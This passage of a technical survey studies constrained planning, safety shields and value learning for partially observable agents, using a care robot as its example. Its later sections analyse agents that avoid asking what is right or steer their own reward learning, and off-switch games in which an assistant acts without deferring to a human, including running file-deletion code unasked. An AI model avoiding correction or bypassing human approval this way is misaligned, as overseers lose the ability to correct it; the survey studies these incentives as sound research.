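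Violations are counted using the agent's belief at the time of each action, not what it learns later. Entering after an "empty" reading counts as 0.027 expected violations even if the robot then finds a resident inside. This avoids penalizing the robot for a reasonable mistake, but it also means that walking in on someone does not by itself make the robot more cautious at the next door. If violations are discounted, the unused allowance grows because the formula divides it by the discount factor γ at each step. With γ = 0.98, it doubles in about 35 steps. Leaving violations undiscounted would give later residents the same protection as earlier ones, but it requires a time limit.

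Ho and colleagues compared their planner with several CPOMDP solvers on six problems, measuring how often the remaining allowance fell below zero. This happened in 36% to 75% of runs with one near-optimal CPOMDP solver and never with their planner. The loss of reward varied widely. In one rover problem their planner earned 11.77 instead of 11.98, but in a larger one, with about 12,500 states, it earned 6.61 instead of 10.78. When the ordinary solver replanned after every step, the allowance still fell below zero in up to 78% of runs.

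The planner may cause some of the lost reward, rather than the stricter rule. The planner must store a separate allowance for each history, so it cannot reuse its results as efficiently as ordinary solvers. It also handles only one kind of cost and may never finish on some problems.

### Learning with a limited memory

These planners all need a model or simulator of the environment. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) instead studies an agent that must learn from experience. It proves limits on how far the agent falls short of the best reward and how far it exceeds the budget after a finite amount of training.

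Their agent remembers only its last l actions and l + 1 observations, and treats each possible window of these as a state of an ordinary constrained MDP. The agent cannot distinguish two histories that end in the same window, even if earlier events should have led to different beliefs.

The proof therefore assumes filter stability, which means that old information loses its importance at a steady rate. If two agents with different beliefs perform the same action and receive the same observation, the difference between their beliefs must shrink by at least a fraction κ, whatever the beliefs, action and observation. The difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to any event. After l steps, it is at most (1 − κ)ˡ.

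The care robot at the closed door does not satisfy this assumption. Suppose two robots believe that a room is occupied with probabilities 0.1 and 0.01. After an "occupied" reading from the 90% sensor, their beliefs are 0.5 and 0.083, so the difference has grown from 0.09 to about 0.42. An "empty" reading then returns both beliefs to their original values. If nobody enters or leaves, old readings remain as informative as new ones. The assumption is more plausible where people come and go so often that yesterday's readings are little help in predicting whether the room is occupied today.

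This restricts which norms the guarantee can cover. A robot that walked in on someone in a dark room an hour ago may still owe an apology, but if its window is short, it will have forgotten the reason. A fixed but unknown house rule raises the same difficulty, because the robot may have received the evidence about it long ago.

#### What the guarantee requires

If filter stability holds, the total reward and total cost of any window-based policy differ between the simplified model and the real problem by at most:

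δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ ÷ (1 − γ)²

This assumes that the reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. An error of (1 − κ)ˡ in the belief can change the expected cost of the next step by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ. It can also change the probabilities of the next observation, and so the discounted total over later steps, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). Together, these errors come to at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ) per step. Summed over all future steps with discounting, they come to at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ)².

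Suppose κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The bound is then 200 × 0.5ˡ, which first falls below 0.1 at l = 11, where it is 0.098. A full window of this length contains 11 actions and 12 observations. With four possible actions and four possible observations, there are 4²³, or about 7 × 10¹³, different windows. The learning algorithm stores a value for every action in every window, so its table would be far too large to be practical.

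An agent may need less than the guarantee requires, because the bound covers the worst case that the assumption allows and actual errors may be much smaller. To be sure of staying within the real budget, the agent can plan with a budget reduced by δ(l). With a short window, δ(l) may be larger than the real budget, so no budget would remain for planning.

#### The gridworld results

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.9. The agent starts at the left edge and must reach a goal on the opposite side, where it stays and receives a reward of 1 per step. Each step in an unsafe cell has a cost of 1. The agent moves as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise in a random direction. It observes only one of five signals, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", rather than its position, and the signal is sometimes random. The threshold for the total cost is about 0.692.

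They first calculated three reference policies with full knowledge of the model:

| Reference policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| With the constraint, position hidden | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Without the constraint, position hidden | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| With the constraint, position visible | 4.162 | 0.692 |

When the position is hidden, the constraint reduces the reward by about 12% and the cost by almost half. Hiding the position from an agent that must respect the constraint reduces its reward by about 18%. Better sensors would therefore increase this agent's reward more than removing the constraint would.

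The two references with a hidden position are approximations. The constrained one also relies on averaging, because at the start of each run it chooses at random between a policy that meets the threshold and one that exceeds it. If the unsafe cells were private rooms, the residents' privacy would depend partly on that random choice.

The next table shows the learning algorithm's results after 10,000 rounds of updates. The bound assumes κ = 0.5 for illustration, since Zaccaria and colleagues do not know κ for their grid. The window counts are based on the grid's five observations, so the 11-step count is even larger than in the calculation above.

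| Window length l | Bound on the error, if κ = 0.5 | Possible full windows | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5 | 1.599 | 1.374 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.885 | 1.233 |
| 2 | 50 | 2,000 | 2.750 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 25 | 40,000 | 3.175 | 0.991 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 800,000 | 3.329 | 0.929 |
| 11 | 0.098 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | not tested | not tested |

Total rewards and costs in this problem cannot exceed 10, so a bound of 12.5 is uninformative. Yet with a window of only four steps, the agent's reward was within 3% of the constrained reference. Its average cost was still 34% above the threshold, and some of the reward probably came from exceeding it. None of the tested windows was long enough to satisfy the constraint.

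Longer windows might reduce the excess, but the window is not the only cause. The figures average over all 10,000 policies produced during training, including the first, which moves at random. Planning with a tighter budget also reduced the cost in a test with a three-step window, but it lowered the reward.

The theoretical guarantee is an average over training too, so any particular policy may exceed the budget, including the last one, which a care home would probably want to use. The main experiments also calculated each policy's value exactly from a known model. In a separate test, the agent estimated these values from 64 runs of 100 steps in each of 10,000 rounds, or 64 million steps in total, not counting some initial practice.

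During those steps, the learning algorithm must also receive every cost, even though the agent cannot see the state that caused it. A simulator can easily supply these costs. In a real care home, someone would have to report each time the robot walked in on a resident, and the robot would have to commit violations to learn how to avoid them.

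## Shields that block actions which might break a rule

Zaccaria and colleagues' agent had to commit violations to learn to avoid them. A shield prevents this by removing dangerous actions before the agent takes them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Designers compute a shield in advance from a rule and a model of the environment. While the agent acts, the shield either gives it a list of allowed actions or replaces a forbidden choice with an allowed one.

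In a POMDP, a shield cannot look up the hidden state, so it relies on the agent's past actions and observations. The agent already has this history, so it learns nothing new about the hidden state from the actions that the shield removes. If a shield instead removed "enter" only when a room was occupied, a robot could tell from the missing action that the room was occupied.

### Tracking the states that remain possible

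*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) presents the method behind most of the experiments below. The shield tracks the set of states that the agent cannot rule out, instead of a full belief. After each action and observation, the new set contains every state that the agent could have reached from the old set and that could have produced the observation.

For example, a robot in a grid may be in column 2 or 3 of the top row. Moving east takes it one cell, or two if it slips, so it could end up in column 3, 4 or 5. If column 5 contains an obstacle, the shield blocks "east", whether the chance of slipping is 20% or 0.01%.

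A shield must look more than one step ahead, because an agent can become trapped long before it breaks a rule. For example, a robot that drives too far from its charger will run out of power whatever it does next. Designers therefore specify states to avoid and goal states to reach. A set of possible states is winning if some policy, starting from any state in the set, never enters a state to avoid and reaches a goal state with probability one. The winning region is the collection of all winning sets. The shield blocks any action that might lead outside the part of this region that the designers have found.

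A set of states may not be winning even if each state would be winning on its own, as with the robot that leaves a lift on one of two identical floors.

The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, and deciding whether a set is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time. Junges and colleagues avoid listing all the sets. They start from the goal and search for simple policies that lead safely to it from other sets. The search uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. They add the sets they find to the region and search again, with the enlarged region as the destination. The search may miss some winning sets, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but not unsafe. The method worked on models with billions of possible sets.

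### Why exact probabilities do not matter

An agent has zero probability of entering a forbidden state only if no possible sequence of events leads there. Lowering an event's probability from 20% to 1% does not change which sequences are possible.

The same is true of reaching the goal. Suppose a resident answers each knock with a probability of 10%, independently of earlier knocks. The chance that 20 knocks go unanswered is then 12%. If the probability of an answer is 1%, that chance rises to 82%. The chance that the resident never answers is zero in both cases, and the shield is identical, though the robot may wait much longer in the second.

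Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) state in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that if the rule includes a goal, a model with exactly the right possible transitions is sufficient to build a shield. If the rule only lists states to avoid, the model must include every transition that can happen, but it may also contain ones that never happen, because these can only make the shield stricter.

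### The care robot at the door

For the care robot, a shield has the same effect as the ban on any risk. The noisy sensor can never rule out "occupied", so the shield blocks entry no matter how many "empty" readings the robot gets.

The robot therefore cannot be certain of finishing its task inside the room without risking a violation, so the starting set is not winning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, notes that when no safe action exists, the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements if possible. Here, the designers could instead drop the goal and keep only the ban, which would let the robot look and wait indefinitely but never enter.

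The robot may enter only after an observation shows that entering would not break the rule. Suppose the home makes an exception for residents who invite the robot in, and the robot can knock. If a reply of "come in" is possible only when someone is inside and consents, the robot may open the door after hearing it. Silence doesn't show that the room is empty, because the resident may be asleep. The robot therefore needs another way to confirm that a room is empty, such as asking a nurse to look inside.

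The model must then treat the nurse's report as infallible. If designers include even a one-in-a-million chance that the nurse overlooks someone, the shield blocks entry even after the nurse reports "empty". If they leave out that chance, the robot can enter, but the guarantee does not cover the nurse's mistakes. Designers still choose which risks to accept when they decide what the model treats as impossible.

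### Learning with a shield

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid-world problems. In Obstacle, for example, a robot crosses a maze of traps and can observe only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or somewhere else. In Refuel, it must not run out of energy. In Evade, it must reach a door before a faster robot catches it. Computing the shields took from 2 seconds for a problem with 37 states to 167 seconds for one with 5,976.

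They trained agents with five reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives the violations for one of these, REINFORCE, averaged over the six problems. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation. For the last two rows, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or gradually, by applying it with a falling probability.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
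|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded agent broke the rule in 63% of its training episodes. Gradually removing the shield might suit a norm that allows rare violations, but it gives up the guarantee that the agent will comply.

The shield also helped agents earn rewards. In Obstacle, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. In Evade, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the door from about 1% to 8%. Learning agents usually improved faster too, because they spent more of their episodes where they could reach the goal.

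Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent in Obstacle the set of possible states and the list of actions a shield would allow, but left it free to ignore them. It did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the ordinary observations.

The shield made little difference to the learning agent's reward in Evade, where it mostly prevented very unlikely collisions. It could also reduce the reward in very short episodes of Refuel, where an unshielded agent sometimes reached the goal by risking an empty battery, while the shielded agent turned back to recharge and ran out of time.

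### Splitting a large problem into parts

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) added shields to a tree search that plans while the agent is running. They compared checking only the agent's next action with checking every action in the search's simulations. The second approach usually collected more reward, because the planner no longer counted reward it might gain by breaking the rule later.

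They also divided large problems into smaller ones. In a building with four rooms, the method first finds the winning sets for the room that contains the goal. Those sets become the goal for the neighbouring rooms, and the process repeats outwards. The combined winning region can be smaller than one computed for the whole building at once, because the method may miss a safe route that leaves a room and comes back.

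The next table compares planning without a shield to planning with a divided shield that checks every simulated action. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Problem | States | Visits to unsafe states, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, divided shield | Seconds per step, no shield | Seconds per step, divided shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | 934 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
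| Rocks, 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | 1,092 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | 540 | 0.87 | 1.40 |

The shielded agents never visited an unsafe state. Computing an undivided shield exceeded the one-hour limit for all three of these problems. The effect on return ranged from a large gain in Refuel to a loss of almost half in the largest Rocks problem.

This planner represents the possible states with a sample, initially of 10,000, and Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may miss an unsafe state. In the care robot example, after five "empty" readings, the belief that the room is occupied is about 0.000004. A fresh sample of 10,000 states would include no state in which the room is occupied about 96% of the time, and the shield would then let the robot in. Because of sampling, a shield meant to block any risk can therefore allow small risks, even though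 no one chose to tolerate them.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) applies a similar division to learning agents. Each part of the problem has its own shield, and the agent may take an action only if every relevant shield allows it.

| Problem | States | Seconds to compute one shield | Seconds to compute shields for the parts |
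|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Over 100,000 | 1,605 |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Over 100,000 | 4,601 |

They describe the gain as two orders of magnitude, but the largest problem whose size they list has only about five times as many states as the largest that a single shield could handle. The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty. Obstacle, with 257 states, took longer than Evade, with 10,368, probably because a robot that observes so little can confuse almost any group of cells with one another.

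In smaller problems, single and divided shields both prevented every violation. During learning, agents with divided shields succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, but both reached 95% afterwards. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu chose the divisions by hand, mostly by cutting the grid into quadrants. Choosing them may be harder for a rule that does not follow the layout of a building.

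### What the guarantee takes for granted

A shield guarantees that the agent never enters a forbidden state, during training or afterwards, whatever the learning algorithm does. It also ensures that the agent eventually reaches the goal, provided the agent keeps trying every allowed action, but it sets no limit on how long this takes.

A shield's protection depends on the accuracy of its model. If the robot can slip two cells but the model allows for only one, the shield may permit a move into an obstacle. When the rule includes a goal, a model that includes events that can't happen can also cause trouble. For example, the robot could wait forever for a nurse if the model includes that possibility but no nurse ever works on that floor.

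Designers must also express the norm as states to avoid or reach, using a product model if the norm depends on earlier events. Contrary-to-duty obligations cause the same difficulty as in LTL. Once the robot has walked in on someone, it is outside the winning region, and the shield has no basis for preferring "leave at once" to "stay". The 2025 review recommends a fallback for these cases, such as braking or landing for a drone. For a care robot, the fallback could be the contrary-to-duty obligation itself.

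### Are shields too cautious?

A shield that treats every possible state alike may block nearly every action. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested such a shield on systems with error-prone perception. In a simulation of an aircraft following a runway centreline by camera, with error rates taken from real perception data, the shield had no winning set and blocked almost every run from the first step. It did well at balancing a pole on a cart, where each observation nearly identifies the state.

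Some of this caution comes from how designers build the shield. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compared two shields for agents that must cross a grid without colliding or communicating. In one test, two randomly moving agents that could see two cells away collided in 73% of runs without a shield. Both shields prevented every collision, but agents reached their targets in only 5% of runs with the stricter shield, which often made them stay where they were. With the other shield, which used a separate rule for each combination of observations, they reached their targets in 93% of runs. However, when the agents could see nothing around them, this second shield had no safe action available in 33% of runs.

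Scarbro and Mangal instead allow some risk. Their shield permits an action if a shield with perfect information would probably allow it. They account for uncertainty about the sensor by considering every error rate consistent with the test data.

Suppose the care home tests its sensor 100 times in occupied rooms and 100 times in empty ones, and it is wrong ten times in each set. A 95% confidence interval for each error rate runs from about 5% to 18%. At the estimated rate of 10%, one "empty" reading leaves a 2.7% risk that the room is occupied, which is within the 5% limit. At the top of the interval, the risk is 5.1%, so the robot must look again.

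The next table gives results at the settings with the fewest failures. A run is "stuck" if the shield blocks every action.

| Problem | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Possible states | – | Almost all | Almost none |
| Aircraft | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Aircraft | Range of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | Possible states | 1–2% | 98–99% | Almost none |
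| Obstacle | Single belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle | Range of beliefs | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Allowing some risk makes the aircraft usable, but the aircraft still leaves its safe limits in a quarter of runs. The formal guarantee also weakens with every step. If each action is safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 36%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses sets that contain the true state with a chosen probability, and also finds that agents get stuck more often as safety increases.

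In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can both enforce the limit and allow every policy that respects it. Their proof uses fully observable models, which are a special case of POMDPs, so the result also applies to POMDPs.

Suppose a care robot starts each day in the east or west wing with equal probability. Each wing has a shortcut through an occupied room, and taking it breaks a rule. The chance of a violation must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the wings meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both wings always breaks the rule. When the robot is about to take the east shortcut, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the west wing. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it permits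 the policy that always breaks the rule, but if it blocks either one, it also blocks a policy that meets the limit. A limit of zero avoids this conflict because the shield can block both shortcuts.

Heck and colleagues respond with shields that allow as much as possible without exceeding the limit. Such a shield could allow the east shortcut and block the west one, or the reverse. Both options meet the limit, but the choice determines which residents lose their privacy. Their method adds permissions in the order the agent proposes actions, so the residents of the east wing could bear all the risk just because the robot proposed the east shortcut first.

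## Ethics as a hidden fact that the agent can ask about

Shields, budgets and bans all require designers to know the norm in advance. Abel and colleagues remove that requirement by making the "true" ethical utility function part of the hidden state of a POMDP. This function assigns a number to everything the agent might do. The agent does not know which of several candidate functions is the true one, but it can improve its belief by asking someone.

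### Why an agent might avoid learning what is right

The model responds to a problem with an earlier design. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied an agent that averages several candidate utility functions, weighting each by the probability that it is correct:

value of action a = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u u(w) P(u is correct | w)

Here w is a possible future, including any answers the agent hears; e is the agent's evidence so far; and u is a candidate utility function.

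In Armstrong's Cake or Death example, the agent considers two utility functions equally likely to be correct. One awards 1 for each cake the agent bakes for someone, and the other awards 1 for each person it kills. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people. Before choosing, it can also ask which function is correct. Asking doesn't reduce its utility, and the answer removes its uncertainty.

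A small mistake in the formula makes the agent refuse to ask. Suppose it uses its present probabilities to value what it will do after hearing the answer. A cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, whatever the answer is. Asking leads to each outcome half the time, so it is worth 1 on average, while killing without asking is worth 1.5. The correct formula uses the probabilities the agent would have after each answer. A cake baked after the answer "cake" is worth 1, and three deaths after the answer "death" are worth 3. Asking is therefore worth 2 on average, as an earlier forum post, *Cake, or death!*, calculates.

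The correct formula still leaves a subtler problem, because the agent can predict an answer without updating its probabilities. Suppose it has worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake, worth 1. If it does not ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5 and killing three people is still worth 1.5, so it kills them despite knowing what it would have heard. If it could instead bake three cakes or kill one person, it would overvalue asking. Hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear an answer it could already predict.

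Armstrong's remedy is a rule called "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to each utility function later must equal the probability it assigns now. But an agent can follow this rule and still avoid information. Suppose cake and death are equally likely to be right, and the agent can produce three units of whichever is easier or one of the other. It will find out which is easier before it acts. Without further information, it expects a value of 1.5 from producing the easier option. If it expects an informant to say that the harder option is right, listening lowers the expected value to 1, even though cake and death remain equally likely overall. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn, but does not know how to build such an agent.

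Armstrong instead proposes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes, a compensating term cancels the expected gain or loss, so the agent has no reason to resist the change or bring it about. Abel and colleagues object that this agent also has no reason to learn what is ethical.

### Why a fixed objective helps

In Abel and colleagues' POMDP, the reward function is fixed. It specifies the reward for each action under each candidate utility function, and new evidence changes only the agent's belief about which candidate is true.

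An agent that can predict the answer must therefore already believe it. In the model, the answer "cake" has probability 1 if baking is right and 0 if killing is right. If the agent is certain that it would hear "cake", it must be certain that baking is right, which makes baking worth 1 and killing worth 0. A reader of *Cake, or death!* had similarly commented that the problem seems to disappear if each possible world specifies what would happen under every strategy, including those the agent does not choose.

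Free information also cannot lower the agent's expected reward, because the agent could always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. In symbols, where b_o is the belief after observation o:

Σ_o Pr(o) max_a Σ_s b_o(s) R(s, a) ≥ max_a Σ_s b(s) R(s, a)

Neth (2025) notes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that this result, which I. J. Good proved in 1967, assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is NP-hard in general, so a practical agent may only approximate it. Neth points out that an agent with any doubt about its own updating can have reason to refuse free information.

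Modelling the agent's uncertainty as a POMDP does not by itself ensure that the agent will ask. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) trained an agent whose states included its beliefs about the correct reward, and it still avoided asking. The agent moves around a small grid that contains money, a stethoscope and two parents. The money is worth 10 if the agent's proper career is banking, and the stethoscope is worth 1 if it is medicine. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Visiting either parent settles which career is proper, and until then the agent gives the two equal weight.

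In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids them and takes the money, which it values at 4.9. By the standard its parents would have given, it earns −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. The agent makes this mistake because its reward depends on whether it has asked, not on a fact that was already true. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the environment alone determines the reward function, as it does in Abel and colleagues' model.

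Armstrong and colleagues make the learning process uninfluenceable by defining the correct career as the one the mother would name if the agent asked her. This definition matters when the parents may disagree. The original agent asks the father, who is closer, and earns an average of 2.45 by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asks her. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whose answer counts and what qualifies as asking. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to steer it.

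### Cake or Death as a POMDP

Abel and colleagues' version has two hidden states, one in which baking is right and one in which killing is right. The agent earns a reward of 1 for baking when baking is right, 3 for killing when killing is right, and 0 otherwise. Asking carries no penalty and always gives the true answer.

| Policy | Value if baking is right | Value if killing is right | Expected value at equal odds |
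|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The best policy is to ask, which Abel and colleagues call sensible. But if the answer is that killing is ethical, the agent kills three people. The model maximises a utility and has no constraint to prevent this. If designers added a ban on killing, the agent's best option would be to bake at once, for an expected value of 0.5. It would have no reason to ask because it would bake whatever the answer was.

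Moral doubt alone does not make this agent cautious. If the probability that baking is right is p, baking has an expected reward of p and killing has one of 3(1 − p), so without the option to ask, the agent kills unless it is at least 75% sure that killing is wrong. The general reason, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game*, is that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the candidate reward functions were the true one.

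The agent has only a weak incentive to ask. At equal odds, asking is worth only 0.5 more than killing at once, so the agent would kill without asking if asking carried a penalty of more than 0.5. It would do the same if the discount factor were below 0.75, because asking delays the reward by one step.

The agent also needs a reliable informant. If the informant is right 90% of the time, killing after being told "killing is right" has an expected value of 2.7, compared with 0.1 for baking. Designers could add a penalty for killing when it is wrong, but the penalty would have to be above 26 to stop the agent from killing after that answer. Without the penalty, if the informant is right less than 75% of the time, the agent kills regardless of the answer.

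These results also depend on how designers scale the two utility functions. If they multiplied the value of cakes by four, baking at once would be worth 2 and would beat killing at once, even though each function would still rank the actions the same way. After a fully reliable answer, the scale doesn't affect what the agent does next, because only one function still counts. Before that, the scale affects what the agent does and how much it will give up to ask.

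### Burning Room

Abel and colleagues' second example is closer to a realistic robot task. A person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. It can take a short route through the fire, take a longer route around it, or ask. The rewards are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The person receives the object by the short route | 10 |
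| The person receives the object by the long route | 6 |
| The object burns | −10 |
| The robot burns, and the person cares more about the object | −5 |
| The robot burns, and the person cares more about the robot | −20 |
| The robot asks | −0.5 |

In a fire, the robot burns with probability 0.7 if it takes the short route, and the object burns with probability 0.05 if the robot takes the long route. Without a fire, the robot should take the short route and earn a reward of 10. Abel and colleagues conclude that in a fire, the robot should ask which matters more, then take the short route if the answer is the object and the long route if the answer is the robot.

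At equal odds, their printed values do not support this conclusion. They value the long route at 5.7 whether the robot or the object matters more, and the short route at −11 if the robot matters more and 6.5 if the object does. Without discounting, asking is worth 0.5 × 5.7 + 0.5 × 6.5 − 0.5 = 5.6, slightly less than the 5.7 from taking the long route at once.

However, the figure of 5.7 is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the −10 for a burned object. Including it reduces the value of the long route to 5.2 and the value of asking to 5.35. Asking is then better, as Abel and colleagues concluded, but only by 0.15. A discount factor below about 0.974 would make the long route better again.

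The printed values for the short route also rest on inconsistent assumptions about whether the person receives the object if the robot burns. The −11 equals 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, so the person receives the object only if the robot survives. The 6.5 equals 10 − 0.7 × 5, so the person always receives it. The next table applies each assumption consistently, again with equal odds, no discounting and the corrected value of 5.2 for the long route.

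| What happens to the object if the robot burns | Short route, robot matters more | Short route, object matters more | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person still receives it | −4 | 6.5 | 5.35 | Ask |
| The person does not receive it, with no further penalty | −11 | −0.5 | 4.7 | Long route |
| It burns too, with the −10 penalty | −18 | −7.5 | 4.7 | Long route |

Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the object reaches the person even when the robot burns, perhaps because the robot throws it clear. Otherwise the long route is better whichever the person values more, so the answer wouldn't change the robot's choice. If the object would still reach the person, the robot should ask when its belief that the object matters more is between about 38% and 95%. Below that range it should take the long route, and above it the short route, without asking in either case.

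The example also leaves unclear whether the robot can see the fire. The robot's policies depend on whether there is a fire, but the listed observations are only the two possible answers and a blank. Suppose the robot cannot see the fire and the object always survives. If the chance of a fire is below about 30%, the robot should take the short route even if it knows the person cares more about the robot. The robot then has no reason to ask, so the value of learning about someone's preferences can depend on another fact the robot is unsure of.

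### Would the agent experiment on people?

Abel and colleagues note that the agent will not gather information if the expected penalty for doing so is too large. They infer that it would not carry out horrible medical experiments to find out whether such experiments are highly unethical. This follows only if the agent's initial beliefs and the rewards already make the expected penalty for the experiments large enough.

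Suppose each experiment has a value of 1 if the experiments are acceptable and −1,000 if they are not, and the agent is 99% sure that they are not. A single experiment has an expected value of about −990, so the agent refuses. But suppose the first experiment would reveal whether they are acceptable, and the agent could perform N experiments in total. Running one and continuing only if they are acceptable has an expected value of 0.01N − 990. Without discounting, the agent will run the first experiment if N is above 99,000.

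A discount factor of 0.99 prevents this, because an endless series of acceptable experiments would be worth only 100. But if the agent assigned a probability of only 5% to the experiments being wrong, trying one would have an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 50 = 45. The agent would try one to find out whether they were wrong, even though a single experiment with none to follow would have an expected value of about −49.

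The inference is safer if the agent can get the same information by asking someone. Asking reduces its reward by 0.5, which is less than experimenting does, so the agent has no reason to experiment for that information. But designers who want to rule out such experiments under all circumstances need a hard constraint, which this model does not include.

### What the designers still have to supply

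Abel and colleagues criticise rule-based systems because designers must write the ethical rules in advance, but their own approach requires a list of candidate utility functions. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, makes a similar point. Designers no longer have to commit to a single ethical position, but they must still write the utility functions and ensure that the agent's observations can reveal what is right.

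Asking also stands in for more complicated ways of learning. Abel and colleagues suggest that agents could learn from demonstrations, feedback or ordinary language, and an agent might also infer norms from how others behave. If an agent's teachers disagree, designers could make one person responsible for teaching it or have it combine several people's preferences, a choice that Abel and colleagues leave open.

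Planning is another obstacle, because finding the best policy is intractable in general even when the agent has a limited number of steps, and no algorithm can solve every problem without that limit. Abel and colleagues therefore propose looking for approximate methods that guarantee a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the ethical optimum. They solved only two toy problems, each with a few relevant policies.

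### When the informant is also a decision-maker

In an assistance game, the person who knows what is right also chooses how to act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) defines a version in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The human therefore has a reason to teach it, and the robot to learn it. Solving a single POMDP with one state for each combination of world state and candidate reward function gives the best pair of policies, so 16 rooms and ten candidates would require 160 states. In the off-switch game, also from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, the robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. If the human always approves good actions and rejects bad ones, proposing is never worse than the alternatives. Neth shows how sensitive this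 result is to human mistakes. Suppose a robot thinks that booking a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5. If the user's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the robot does better to book without asking.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI assistant may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human if the two see different things. In one example, the human knows which of two operating systems a computer runs, and the assistant knows whether some file-deletion code is old or new. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while new code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always defers,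 the best expected payoff is 1. If it defers only on new code and runs old code without asking, the payoff rises to 1.75, because old code then also runs on the old system. The human would have blocked it there, being unable to tell it from new code. If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, some optimal policy always defers. But giving the human more information does not always lead to more deference. In a variant with three system versions, letting the human see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the best expected payoff from 1 to 4/3. To achieve this, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking, whereas before it would have deferred on both.

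## Inferring norms from what others do

In an assistance game, the agent learns from someone who wants to teach it, whereas newcomers to a workplace learn many of its rules by watching colleagues do their own work.

Suppose a newly arrived care robot wonders whether the home has a rule against crossing a certain part of the hall. It starts with a belief of 0.1 that the rule exists. Without the rule, it expects each passer-by to cross the zone with probability 0.3, and with the rule it expects nobody to. Ten people walk by, and all of them avoid the zone. This has probability 1 under the rule and 0.7¹⁰, about 0.028, without it, so the belief rises to:

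0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.028) ≈ 0.80

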